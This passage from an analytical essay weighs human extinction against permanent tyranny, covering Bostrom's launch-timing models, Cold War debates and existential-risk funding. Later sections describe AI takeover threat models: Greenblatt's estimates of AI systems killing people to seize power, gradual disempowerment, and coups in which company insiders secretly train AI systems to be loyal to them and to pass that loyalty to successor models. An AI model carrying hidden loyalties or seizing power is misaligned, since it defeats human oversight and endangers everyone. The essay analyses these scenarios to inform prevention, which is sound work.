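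A miserable life of normal length hardly changes the result, because 40 bad years are few compared with 1,400 good ones. But the technology that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep them alive and suffering for that long. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, and would last as long, the threshold halves, from 33% to 17% in the 60-year case.

Most failures might still kill everyone. If one in a hundred instead led to 1,400 years at −10, *D* would average 140 and the threshold would be 88%. At −100, the threshold would be 49%. So a small chance of a terrible outcome lowers the threshold substantially only if the outcome is bad enough.

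The best wait is also longer if failure is worse than death. With a 50% initial risk, 10% safety progress and no discounting, it rises from 9.4 to about 16 years if failure means 1,400 years at a quality of life of −1. With 1% progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting about 36 years.

None of Bostrom's models includes an outcome like this. His formula requires quality of life to be positive both before and after the launch. He sets aside a list of "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds, but, as some readers objected, torture and slavery are not arcane. He mentions totalitarian rule only as a danger of trying to enforce a pause.

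The gap is most serious in his conclusion, where he says the maximum tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could exceed his figures, plausibly reaching 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. But survival is good only if the survivors have lives worth living.

### Children, other cures and consent

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. Even a modest concern for them can change the answer a lot. One reader of the forum version suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress, they would then wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

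Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or deserve some seats in a moral parliament, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

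People alive today may also want their grandchildren to grow up, or their language and religion to last. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. This argument covers only relatives who already exist, and it leaves out the wish for the world to carry on, which Scheffler thinks many of our projects depend on. A person-affecting view that counted what people want, as well as how long and how well they live, would favor more caution.

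Bostrom accepts that a cure for ageing from ordinary medicine, or from less powerful AI, could justify delaying superintelligence for much longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is. When a reader complained about this, he answered that progress on longevity had been slow and that a civilisation that waits for it might collapse in the meantime. Both points are reasonable, but without an estimate we can't tell how much the possibility of a cure should lengthen the wait.

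In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to defend a modest claim about what one moral view implies, while readers come away believing that the world should hurry. Häggström points out that launching at once is sometimes the best choice in the models even at a 95% risk. That result holds only when there is no safety progress and no discounting. With a 3% discount rate and equal quality of life, the best choice in the same case is never to launch. Still, his worry about how policymakers will read the paper is fair, because the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than the discount rate.

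Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He admits that requiring everyone's consent may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

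A defender of Bostrom could reply that a ban also affects people who didn't agree to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. This is a good reason to take their wishes seriously, but a dying patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, which is nearly over. Choosing a launch for everyone would also risk the lives of children who have seventy years ahead of them.

### How long to wait for humanity's sake

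The surgery comparison also fails because other people survive when a patient dies on the operating table, while a launch that kills everyone also destroys humanity's future. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for another time, but notes that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they lower existential risk, as he argued in "Astronomical Waste".

On the impersonal view, the lost time itself hardly matters, so the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else ends humanity's prospects first. Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and the initial risk and safety progress are still 50% and 10%. Waiting about 38 years, until the risk at launch is below 1%, then gives humanity the best chance of a good future. That chance is about 95%, compared with about 81% after the 9.4-year wait that is best for people alive today. But on Bostrom's death rate,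 the longer wait lowers the chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch from 64% to 39%.

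## Staying alive without freedom or control

Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence assume that a failed launch kills everyone. A failed launch might instead leave billions of people alive under the permanent rule of an AI system, or of whoever controls one. Philosophers argued about a similar outcome during the Cold War, asking whether surrendering to a dictatorship would be better than risking a nuclear war that could end humanity.

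### Surrender or nuclear war

In early 1958, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell said that if the Soviet Union refused a reasonable agreement on nuclear disarmament, the West should disarm alone. According to a *Time* report quoted in Christianity Today, he thought this would probably put the Communists in charge, but that living under them would be better than facing a nuclear war. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher who had moved from Marxism to fierce anti-Communism, attacked this view in the *New Leader* in April, and the two traded articles there until July.

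Hook denied that survival matters most. He wrote that it is better to be a live jackal than a dead lion, but only if you are a jackal (quoted in The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook*, 1984). He also thought Russell had offered a false choice. Hook (1962) pointed out that the world was then neither at war nor under Communist rule, and that the balance of terror might hold until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls. He argued that if the West announced it would sooner surrender than fight, the Soviet Union would have no reason to compromise, and the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

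Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, replied that fighting couldn't deliver what Hook wanted either. Even in the best case, the survivors of a nuclear war would live under harsh governments that rationed every necessity. He thought dying for a cause is noble if it helps the cause, as it might have for Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death. But a war that killed everyone would leave no one to build a free society or a Communist one. Russell added that a nuclear war would kill millions of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel and hadn't agreed to die for it.

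The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lived through Nazi rule with his Jewish wife, took the threat of dictatorship as seriously as the threat of the bomb. Time's *Books* (1961) quotes him comparing them: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living." According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), Jaspers refused to accept surrender to total rule as a way to avoid nuclear war. He thought that people without freedom would survive as organisms but wouldn't live a truly human life, and that being willing to sacrifice one's life for something better is part of what makes us human.

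The political scientist Hans Morgenthau admired Jaspers's book, but his own essay on nuclear death suggests a problem with it. People who give their lives for a cause usually expect others to survive, remember them and enjoy what they died for. If a nuclear war kills the others too, the sacrifice loses much of its point.

### Whether tyranny can end

Russell preferred surrender to extinction mainly because tyrannies, unlike extinction, don't last. Past generations had reformed or overthrown many dreadful ones, and he expected the same to happen to Communism, even if it was as bad as its worst enemies believed. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible," he wrote.

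We can see how much depends on this premise by putting extinction at 0 and a free future at 1. Suppose that a tyranny that lasts forever is worth −1, that a tyranny has a chance *e* of ending, and that humanity recovers its full prospects if it does. Surrender is then worth *e* − (1 − *e*), or 2*e* − 1. Resistance is worth 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that it leads to extinction and we assume that it otherwise preserves freedom. Surrender is better if *p* is greater than 2(1 − *e*):

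- If tyranny has a 95% chance of ending, people should surrender once the risk of extinction is above 10%.
- If tyranny has a 60% chance of ending, the risk has to be above 80%.
- If tyranny has less than a 50% chance of ending, even certain extinction is better than surrender.

If permanent tyranny is merely poor, with a value of 0.1, surrender is always better than certain extinction. If there is a 50% chance that the tyranny ends, surrender is better than resistance once the risk of extinction is above 45%.

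Hook and Russell also disagreed about *p*. Hook thought that being ready to fight made war unlikely, while Russell thought that a war would eventually start by accident, after a false alarm like those in which radar operators had mistaken flocks of birds for missiles. So they could have agreed completely about the value of freedom and still reached opposite conclusions.

Jaspers partly accepted Russell's premise. Time reports his view that if fear of the bomb drove humanity into totalitarian slavery, people might still regain their freedom. But he had seen that Germany owed its liberation to foreign armies. In *The Question of German Guilt*, quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he warned that if the English-speaking countries also fell to dictatorship, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He still didn't think slavery could last forever, but said the hope of its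 ending would then be very distant.

### What might make a dictatorship permanent

"The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how totalitarian regimes have ended. Some lost wars, as Nazi Germany did. Others softened after a leader died and a less fanatical successor took over, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. The existence of freer and richer countries also weakened these regimes, because it showed people that life could be better and gave them somewhere to flee.

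To last, a regime would therefore need to solve the problem of succession and leave no country outside its control. Caplan thought technology might help with succession. Life extension could keep the same dictator in power for centuries, and better surveillance or personality tests could keep anyone with doubts away from power. A world government could meet the second need, even if people had created it to prevent extinction, like the strong world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He thought the chance would be much higher if countries merged into one and much lower if they stayed separate. He also suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

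The 5% is a personal judgement, since nobody has ever observed a world government. But the argument behind it gives a reason to think history may be a poor guide. Russell's evidence came from regimes whose rulers died of old age and relied on human soldiers, police and informers. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If technology cuts the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting that long.

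AI would weaken his premise further. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed tens of thousands of officers and even more informers, and still couldn't read everything it collected. AI systems could read all of it, and wouldn't age or tire of the ideology. But rulers have often been wrong about how long their power would last. The Nazis talked of a thousand-year Reich, but their regime lasted twelve years. A regime that depends on AI would also have to defend its computers against sabotage, rival officials and its own mistakes, and we have no record of how well such regimes do.

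### Dystopias without a dictator

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides permanent dystopias according to who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its will on everyone else. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone likes the situation, but nobody can change it alone. For example, competition might force every country to put all its resources into weapons or growth, because any country that spent more on its people's happiness would fall behind. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have because of a terrible mistake. They might lock in a single fundamentalist religion, never notice some vast injustice, or replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

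Russell's optimism is most convincing for enforced dystopias, since the victims know what is wrong and have a reason to resist. Revolution wouldn't help much in an undesired dystopia, because the new government would face the same competition as the old one. Some people might still escape by agreeing to limit the competition, as countries have sometimes done with arms treaties. A desired dystopia might be the hardest to leave, because few people would try.

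Ord's classification depends on what people want, not on how well they live. People in an undesired dystopia could be fairly comfortable, and those in a desired one might accept great suffering for the sake of their religion.

### If people are content

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government breeds and trains people to enjoy the lives it has planned for them, and gives them a pleasant drug if they feel sad. Almost nobody wants to rebel. Many readers are horrified by this world, even though it could be very good if happiness is all that matters. Its main fault would then be that people could have been happier.

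One explanation is that people under someone else's control aren't free even if they are well treated. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could start beating him at any time. By the same reasoning, people under the control of a benevolent AI would not be free either. Their happiness may also be less secure than it looks, since they could do nothing if the AI's goals changed.

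Another explanation is that contented people can't be relied on to notice mistakes. If the government in Huxley's novel also ran factories full of suffering animals or digital minds, the citizens might not care, because the government had trained them not to. A free society could make the same mistake, but critics would at least have a chance to point it out. The citizens' contentment would also be no evidence that the animals or digital minds were faring well.

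These are good reasons to think that a contented dystopia falls far short of the best future, but much weaker reasons to think it is worse than extinction. Most people in history have lived under rulers they didn't choose and couldn't remove, and few of us think it would have been better if medieval peasants had never been born. Even Jaspers's comparison doesn't imply that total rule is worse than extinction. If total rule only takes away what makes life worth living, it leaves humanity at about 0. To put a future below 0, someone has to think either that its people suffer too much or that being dominated is bad enough to outweigh their happiness.

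Whether a regime is permanent also matters more for humanity than for each person who lives under it. If a woman spends her whole life under a dictatorship, her life is much the same whether the regime falls a year after her death or never falls, though she may have more reason to hope in the first case. But if the regime falls, later generations may be able to choose their own future.

There seems to be no published survey on whether people would choose human extinction or permanent tyranny. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War. In 1961, Gallup asked Americans whether they would fight an all-out nuclear war or live under Communist rule, and about four in five chose war. But they may have expected to survive or win, and Gallup didn't tell them that the war would kill everyone or that Communist rule would never end. The question also encouraged patriotic answers, so the result doesn't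 show that most Americans preferred extinction to tyranny.

### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

Some campaigners warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, which is a different outcome from permanent rule by AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control AI systems, thinks both are possible. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that if AI systems that defy their developers seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction.

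He thinks people could die for three reasons. The AI might kill them to win or keep power, for example with a pandemic. It might build so much industry that it boils the oceans or takes the Earth apart for materials. Or, less probably, it might have picked up goals about people during its training that lead it to kill them or alter them beyond recognition. His guesses for each are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
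|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A large share of people die in another 10% of cases |
| A desire to kill or alter people | 4% | Many people die in another 4% of cases |
| The struggle for power, if industrial expansion hasn't caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including in cases of extinction |

Together these make the chance of extinction about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26% and brings the total to about half.

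The industrial figure would be much higher if keeping people alive greatly slowed the AI or used many of its resources. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI with even a small motive to spare people might therefore do so. It might have acquired a little concern for people in training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at about 20%. Before some further adjustments, this gives people a roughly 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) of surviving the expansion.

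A small motive to keep humans alive could fail if the AI was impatient, or if several AIs were racing each other and none could risk a delay. An AI might also neglect to act on it, as large organisations often neglect cheap things they would quite like to do.

A reader of the Redwood Research post replied that the chance of the AI caring even slightly is no more than 10–15%. He argued that making an AI care about people for their own sake is very hard, and that if developers had managed it, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. An AI with a distorted version of the goal might prefer to simulate crude copies of people that praise it all day. If the chance of the AI having a motive to keep people alive is 12% and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning is unchanged, people would survive the expansion in about 10% of cases instead of 68%.

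The reply seems too confident that an AI would care about people either properly or not at all. Many people care a little about wild animals and still build houses in their habitats. But people have also driven many species to extinction despite caring a little about them, so weak concern isn't much protection. Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the reader and expect everyone to die.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities people can work to avoid, so the taxonomy doesn't establish how likely any of them is.

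An older set of estimates separates death from loss of control more clearly. In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that would kill most people. He gave another 9% chance that most people would die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrived. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building such AI, and in more than half of those cases most people would still be alive.

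All these figures are personal judgements. Christiano warned that his were unstable, and Greenblatt describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Christiano's estimate that half of all takeovers would kill most people looks similar to Greenblatt's, but the similarity is weak confirmation because they rely on many of the same arguments.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which could take even fewer resources. Greenblatt counts a scan as death if the person wouldn't have accepted it on reflection. He also counts unwanted changes to a person's mind as death if they are as bad as death, and notes that other outcomes could be as bad or worse. So his figure for deaths doesn't measure how many survivors would be glad to be alive.

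Greenblatt thinks that whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely makes little difference to what people should do, because humanity would lose control of its future either way. That is true for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, but the difference matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, each person's chance of dying from it is about 10% on Greenblatt's estimate, but 18% if takeovers kill nine people in ten.

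### Losing control gradually

People could lose control without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to keep them going. If AI takes over most of this work, the process might go as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than human workers. Companies that keep employing people lose business to those that don't.
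2. People earn less of the world's income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. Governments get most of their money from companies that run on AI, and use AI in place of officials and soldiers. They lose little if citizens strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.
4. AI systems produce most news, entertainment and companionship, which shapes what people want and believe, including what they think of AI.
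5. The changes reinforce one another. Companies use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws make it easier to replace people. By the time most people want to reverse this, they no longer have the power to do so.

Some people might eventually be unable to afford food or land, so a gradual loss of control could still end in extinction. Under Ord's classification, this would be an undesired dystopia, and the victims would have no ruler to overthrow.

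Oil-rich states give some evidence for the third step. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are dictatorships. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. If people secure strong political rights and a share of the wealth before AI replaces their work, they may be able to keep both.

The main objection is that AI systems that do what people ask could help them see the danger and prevent it. Voters could tax AI companies, own shares in them or ban AI from certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition with rivals discourages each country from slowing down. This pressure is real, but governments have sometimes accepted a competitive disadvantage, as when they limited child labour. The argument shows how people could lose control gradually, but not that they would fail to act in time.

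The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* objects more broadly that AI is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. If so, AI will spread slowly enough for laws and institutions to adapt. But even tools can shift power from one group to another. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could erode liberal democracy while working exactly as intended, simply by strengthening existing trends such as the concentration of capital. His argument doesn't require AI systems to have their own goals or be superintelligent.

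### Seizing power with AI

A small group could also use AI to take power on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. AI soldiers and officials might remove that obstacle by obeying orders that people would refuse. When hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

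Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to her, and those systems might pass the loyalty on when they help build their successors. Armies and government departments that bought the systems would not know about this loyalty. Finally, the leaders of a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons that nobody else has.

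A coup that combined these might begin at a company whose AI has started to do most of its own research. The company pulls ahead of its rivals, and an executive secretly makes the systems loyal to her. The army then adopts them, first for planning and later to control drones. When she gives the order, the drones obey her, and there are too few human soldiers left to stop them.

Each of these steps could fail. Rivals may have AI that is nearly as good, and an army would be foolish to hand over its weapons without testing the systems that control them. Testers might miss a well-hidden loyalty, but the plotters couldn't be sure of that. A coup in one country also wouldn't give its leader control of the world, because other countries could resist and several have nuclear weapons. To establish a permanent world dictatorship, the plotters would have to succeed in a national coup, overcome foreign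 opposition and keep power for good. If each step had a 20% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. Those numbers are invented, and the later steps could be much easier for a group whose AI lead kept growing.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors check them for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. They also want military AI to follow the law rather than any one leader. Making AI more obedient wouldn't be enough, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey someone plotting a coup.

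Some of the people best placed to seize power have acknowledged the danger. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included AI companies among the groups that might misuse powerful AI to take control.

A dictator who took power this way would probably have more reason than an indifferent AI to keep people alive. He might want admirers, or care about his family and his country. But he could also want revenge on his enemies, and with advanced AI he could keep punishing them for as long as he liked. Human rule therefore seems less likely than AI rule to end in extinction, but it could be more likely to involve deliberate cruelty.

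## Whether survival should come first, and what each view would fund

Nobody can reverse human extinction. If humanity survives, later generations may overthrow a bad government, notice today's moral mistakes, or even decide that civilisation should end. So someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good has a reason to keep humanity going for now and leave the decision to people who know more.

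People with very different values can accept this option-value argument. MacAskill can hope that survivors will reach a near-best future, while someone with suffering-focused views can hope that the survivors will decide not to settle space. Johnson's version is that people who are alive can still solve their other problems.

### What survivors would need

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that people in the worst futures won't be able to use the option. If they could think carefully about their situation and agree on what to do, their world probably wouldn't be so terrible.

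Survivors have to be free to act on what they decide, and people under a permanent dictatorship are not. Even without a dictator, survivors might be unable to act together. DiGiovanni, whom the post quotes, points out that if people settle space before they have thought enough about ethics, their settlements may be too far apart to coordinate, since a message to another large galaxy would take millions of years.

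Survivors also have to know that something is wrong, and they may never find out if their economy runs on digital minds that suffer but can't say so.

Finally, they have to be willing to choose well. One reader of the post expects that even free and thoughtful people might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or punish dissenters very cruelly. The reader thinks the argument works best for a person keeping their own options open, because humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person would. Reflection gives little reassurance if the goals behind it are bad, as when an AI that cares only about paperclips considers whether to make them green or blue.

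Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of bad future are equally likely. One is worth −1, and its people have a 90% chance of ending it, which would bring its value to 0. The other is worth −10, and its people cannot end it. If neither future could be ended, the average value would be −5.5. The chance of ending the first raises the average only to −5.05. That removes about 8% of the expected harm, even though the average chance of ending a bad future is 45%, because only the milder future can be ended.

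Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour reducing extinction risk but think the option-value argument for it is weak. They argue that people good enough to decide against settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly well anyway. Most of the expected harm, in their view, comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't make that choice.

### How much of the argument survives

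Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, even for people who mainly want to avoid bad futures. A careful civilisation would still have some risks of suffering to reduce, and it might discover something that changes which outcomes look worst. He doesn't think this is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who gives only a small probability, such as 1–20%, to the moral views that put most weight on achieving a great future.

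The objection also applies mainly to the worst futures. In a mediocre future, people may have enough freedom to improve things, just as they abolished slavery without first solving every other problem. If most futures in which humanity survives are like this, the option to improve them could be worth a lot.

Another reader complained that the post's title makes option value in general sound useless, when the post only criticises it as a reason to prevent extinction. Keeping options open can also mean preventing a permanent dictatorship or delaying irreversible decisions. The post's author warns that even a bad lock-in could be useful if it prevents a worse one. For example, a dull world government that lasted forever might keep a sadist from taking over.

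So the argument is a reason to protect both survival and the freedom to change course. This position is closer to MacAskill's viatopia than to the view that existence is the highest value.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of domination, a 70% chance of a mediocre future and a 10% chance of a great one. Domination means that an AI system or a small group rules everyone else forever. Extinction is worth 0, the mediocre future 0.1 and the great future 1. Domination is worth *d*, which could be about 0 if the subjects are fairly comfortable and far below 0 if the rulers torture them.

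Suppose we can move one percentage point of probability in one of three ways:

- **Prevent extinction.** The point goes to the surviving futures in proportion to how likely they already are, so one ninth of it goes to domination, seven ninths to the mediocre future and one ninth to the great one.
- **Prevent domination.** The point goes to the mediocre future.
- **Improve the future.** The point moves from the mediocre future to the great one.

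Per unit of probability shifted, preventing extinction gains (0.1*d* + 0.07 + 0.1)/0.9, preventing domination gains 0.1 − *d*, and improving the future gains 0.9. Shifting the probability by one percentage point gains a hundredth of these amounts.

| | *d* = 0 | *d* = −1 | *d* = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Prevent domination | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| Improve the future | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

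Preventing extinction does harm on average once *d* is below −1.7, because the small chance of domination then outweighs everything good about surviving. Preventing domination becomes better than improving the future once *d* is below −0.8. Someone who scores only survival would count the reduction in extinction risk and give no credit for the other two changes, even if *d* were −10.

We can add option value to the example. If a tenth of mediocre futures later became great, preventing extinction would gain 0.26 instead of 0.19 when *d* is 0. But if *d* is −10, preventing extinction would do good on average only if people under domination had more than an 82% chance of escaping to a mediocre future.

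The example gives little weight to the people alive today. Someone might think that the deaths of eight billion people, apart from the lost future, are as bad as a great future is good. They would add 1 to the value of every future in which people survive. With *d* at 0, preventing extinction would then gain 1.19, while the other two gains would stay at 0.1 and 0.9. So a person can put survival first without thinking that it is all that matters.

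The people we save may not get an average future either. If safety work stops an AI from killing everyone but leaves it in charge, the whole percentage point moves from extinction to domination, and the gain is *d*.

### What it costs to move a percentage point

Above all, the example leaves out cost and tractability. If *d* is 0, preventing extinction is the better use of money only if a dollar spent on it shifts nearly five times as much probability as a dollar spent on improving the future. If *d* is −1, it has to shift nearly twelve times as much. Nobody has measured the actual ratio.

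Estimates of the value of preventing extinction also vary widely. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level, and assumed that without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next million years. In one of their three models, the risk is between 0.005% and 0.014% per century, and the programme costs $18 to $50 for each extra year of life.

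Thorstad objects that something else might kill everyone first. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries after avoiding a pandemic, and the cost of adding a year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. The original calculation also assumes that the programme lowers the risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100.

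In another of the models, the biological risk is much higher, at 0.5% to 2% per century. The cost is then $250 to $1,000 even after both corrections.

We can also count only the eight billion people alive today. At the higher risk, the programme would then prevent between 400,000 and 1.6 million deaths on average, at roughly $156,000 to $625,000 each. That is far below the $10 million the US government is willing to spend to prevent a death. At the lower risk, each death prevented would cost between $22 million and $63 million. These figures exclude the benefit of any smaller pandemics the programme might stop, which could be a large part of its value.

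Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The risk in each century has to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% this century, so the reduction that Bostrom treats as tiny could require making every century about 100,000 times safer.

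These corrections imply that the more dangerous we think future centuries will be, the less we gain by surviving this one. Improving the future also becomes less valuable, because a better civilisation wouldn't last long either. Anyone who expects enormous value from either kind of work has to think that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

### The 2025 forum debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the EA Forum debated whether effective altruists should do more to prevent extinction or to improve the future. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked how far they agreed that, "on the margin", trying to make "our extinction" less likely is better than trying to make the futures in which we survive more valuable.

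In the footnotes, "on the margin" referred to where the next talented person or funder with no preference of their own would do the most good, and "our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. The second option was limited to ways of improving the future other than by preventing extinction, such as preventing an immortal dictatorship.

Users voted by placing their avatar on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could change their vote later. *Best of*, a round-up of the week, shows the final vote as an image. Any average would be hard to interpret, because voters didn't all use the same definition of extinction. Tremlett's definition doesn't count a case where an AI kills every human but goes on to build its own civilisation. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), one user, William Kiely, said he had ignored the definition and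 agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought that the risk from AI deserved the most attention, but a third user asked whether he had voted the wrong way round, because he had disagreed with the statement on the grounds that most AI takeovers would leave some intelligent life.

The definition also affected how likely people thought extinction was. MacAskill and four other guests answered questions in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Moorhouse, who asked one of the questions, put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth would die out this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at between 1% and 5%. By this he meant a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again.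 Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance of extinction at about 90% unless governments stop superintelligence from being developed. He expected an AI to wipe out all life on Earth, and doubted that the AI would count as life or matter morally.

MacAskill and Mogensen also disagreed about lock-in. MacAskill thought it was quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

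Many voters who favoured preventing extinction doubted that anyone could do much to improve the far future. Tremlett also felt uneasy about shaping it, because visions that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad today. One user replied that if every generation's vision turns out to be bad, there is less reason to save the future. But people who are poor at designing a future can still leave it to others who will do better.

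Voters on the other side worried that people would treat digital minds as they now treat livestock, or thought too few people were working on how to reach a worthwhile future. One voter argued that extinction already gets attention from very rich people, and cited an estimate from the charity Animal Advocacy Careers that farmed animal advocacy receives less than $200 million a year worldwide. This figure suggests animals are neglected, but it is only indirect evidence about spending on s-risks. Budgets for the other causes are hard to separate, since the same grant for AI safety might help prevent extinction, domination and suffering.

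The vote was not a representative survey, because people chose whether to take part, on a site for effective altruists, and could read each other's reasons before voting. *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists 175 comments on the discussion thread and 154 on the symposium, but one person could write many of them. Coleman and colleagues' surveys suggest that the general public may well hold different views.

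Some users disliked the debate itself. jackva thought that few projects clearly help with only one of the two aims, and that talking in public about trading extinction against other losses would put people off. Dan Keys compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it might make your life much worse if you survived.

### What each view would fund

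The table gives a rough judgement of how much each view has to gain from five kinds of work, without accounting for cost. "Survival first" here means a view that values little besides survival.

| Work | Survival first | Avoiding existential catastrophe | Better futures | Suffering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defence | High | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| AI alignment | High | High | High | Medium |
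| Limits on concentrated power | Low | High | High | High |
| Preventing the worst AI conflicts | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rights of digital minds | Low | Medium | High | High |

**Pandemic defence** is the clearest case for anyone who puts survival first. Mogensen suggested in the symposium that an engineered pandemic may be the main way for intelligent life on Earth to end, because he doubts that another species would develop anything like human culture. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would also save lives in smaller outbreaks. People with suffering-focused views can support these measures because they prevent illness and death, even if they don't want to spend their own limited money on them.

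Some methods of preventing extinction can make other bad outcomes more likely. Worldwide surveillance might catch more terrorists trying to make a virus, but it would also help a dictator stay in power. MacAskill and Assadi's world-government example involves much the same trade-off. Masks and clean air protect people from a virus without this trade-off.

**AI alignment** matters on every view, because an AI takeover could kill everyone, leave people alive without control, or create huge numbers of suffering minds. MacAskill warned in *Existential Choices Debate Week* that, under the debate's definition, most alignment work counted as improving the future. Someone could therefore think that stopping superintelligence from killing humans was the most important task and still vote against prioritising extinction prevention.

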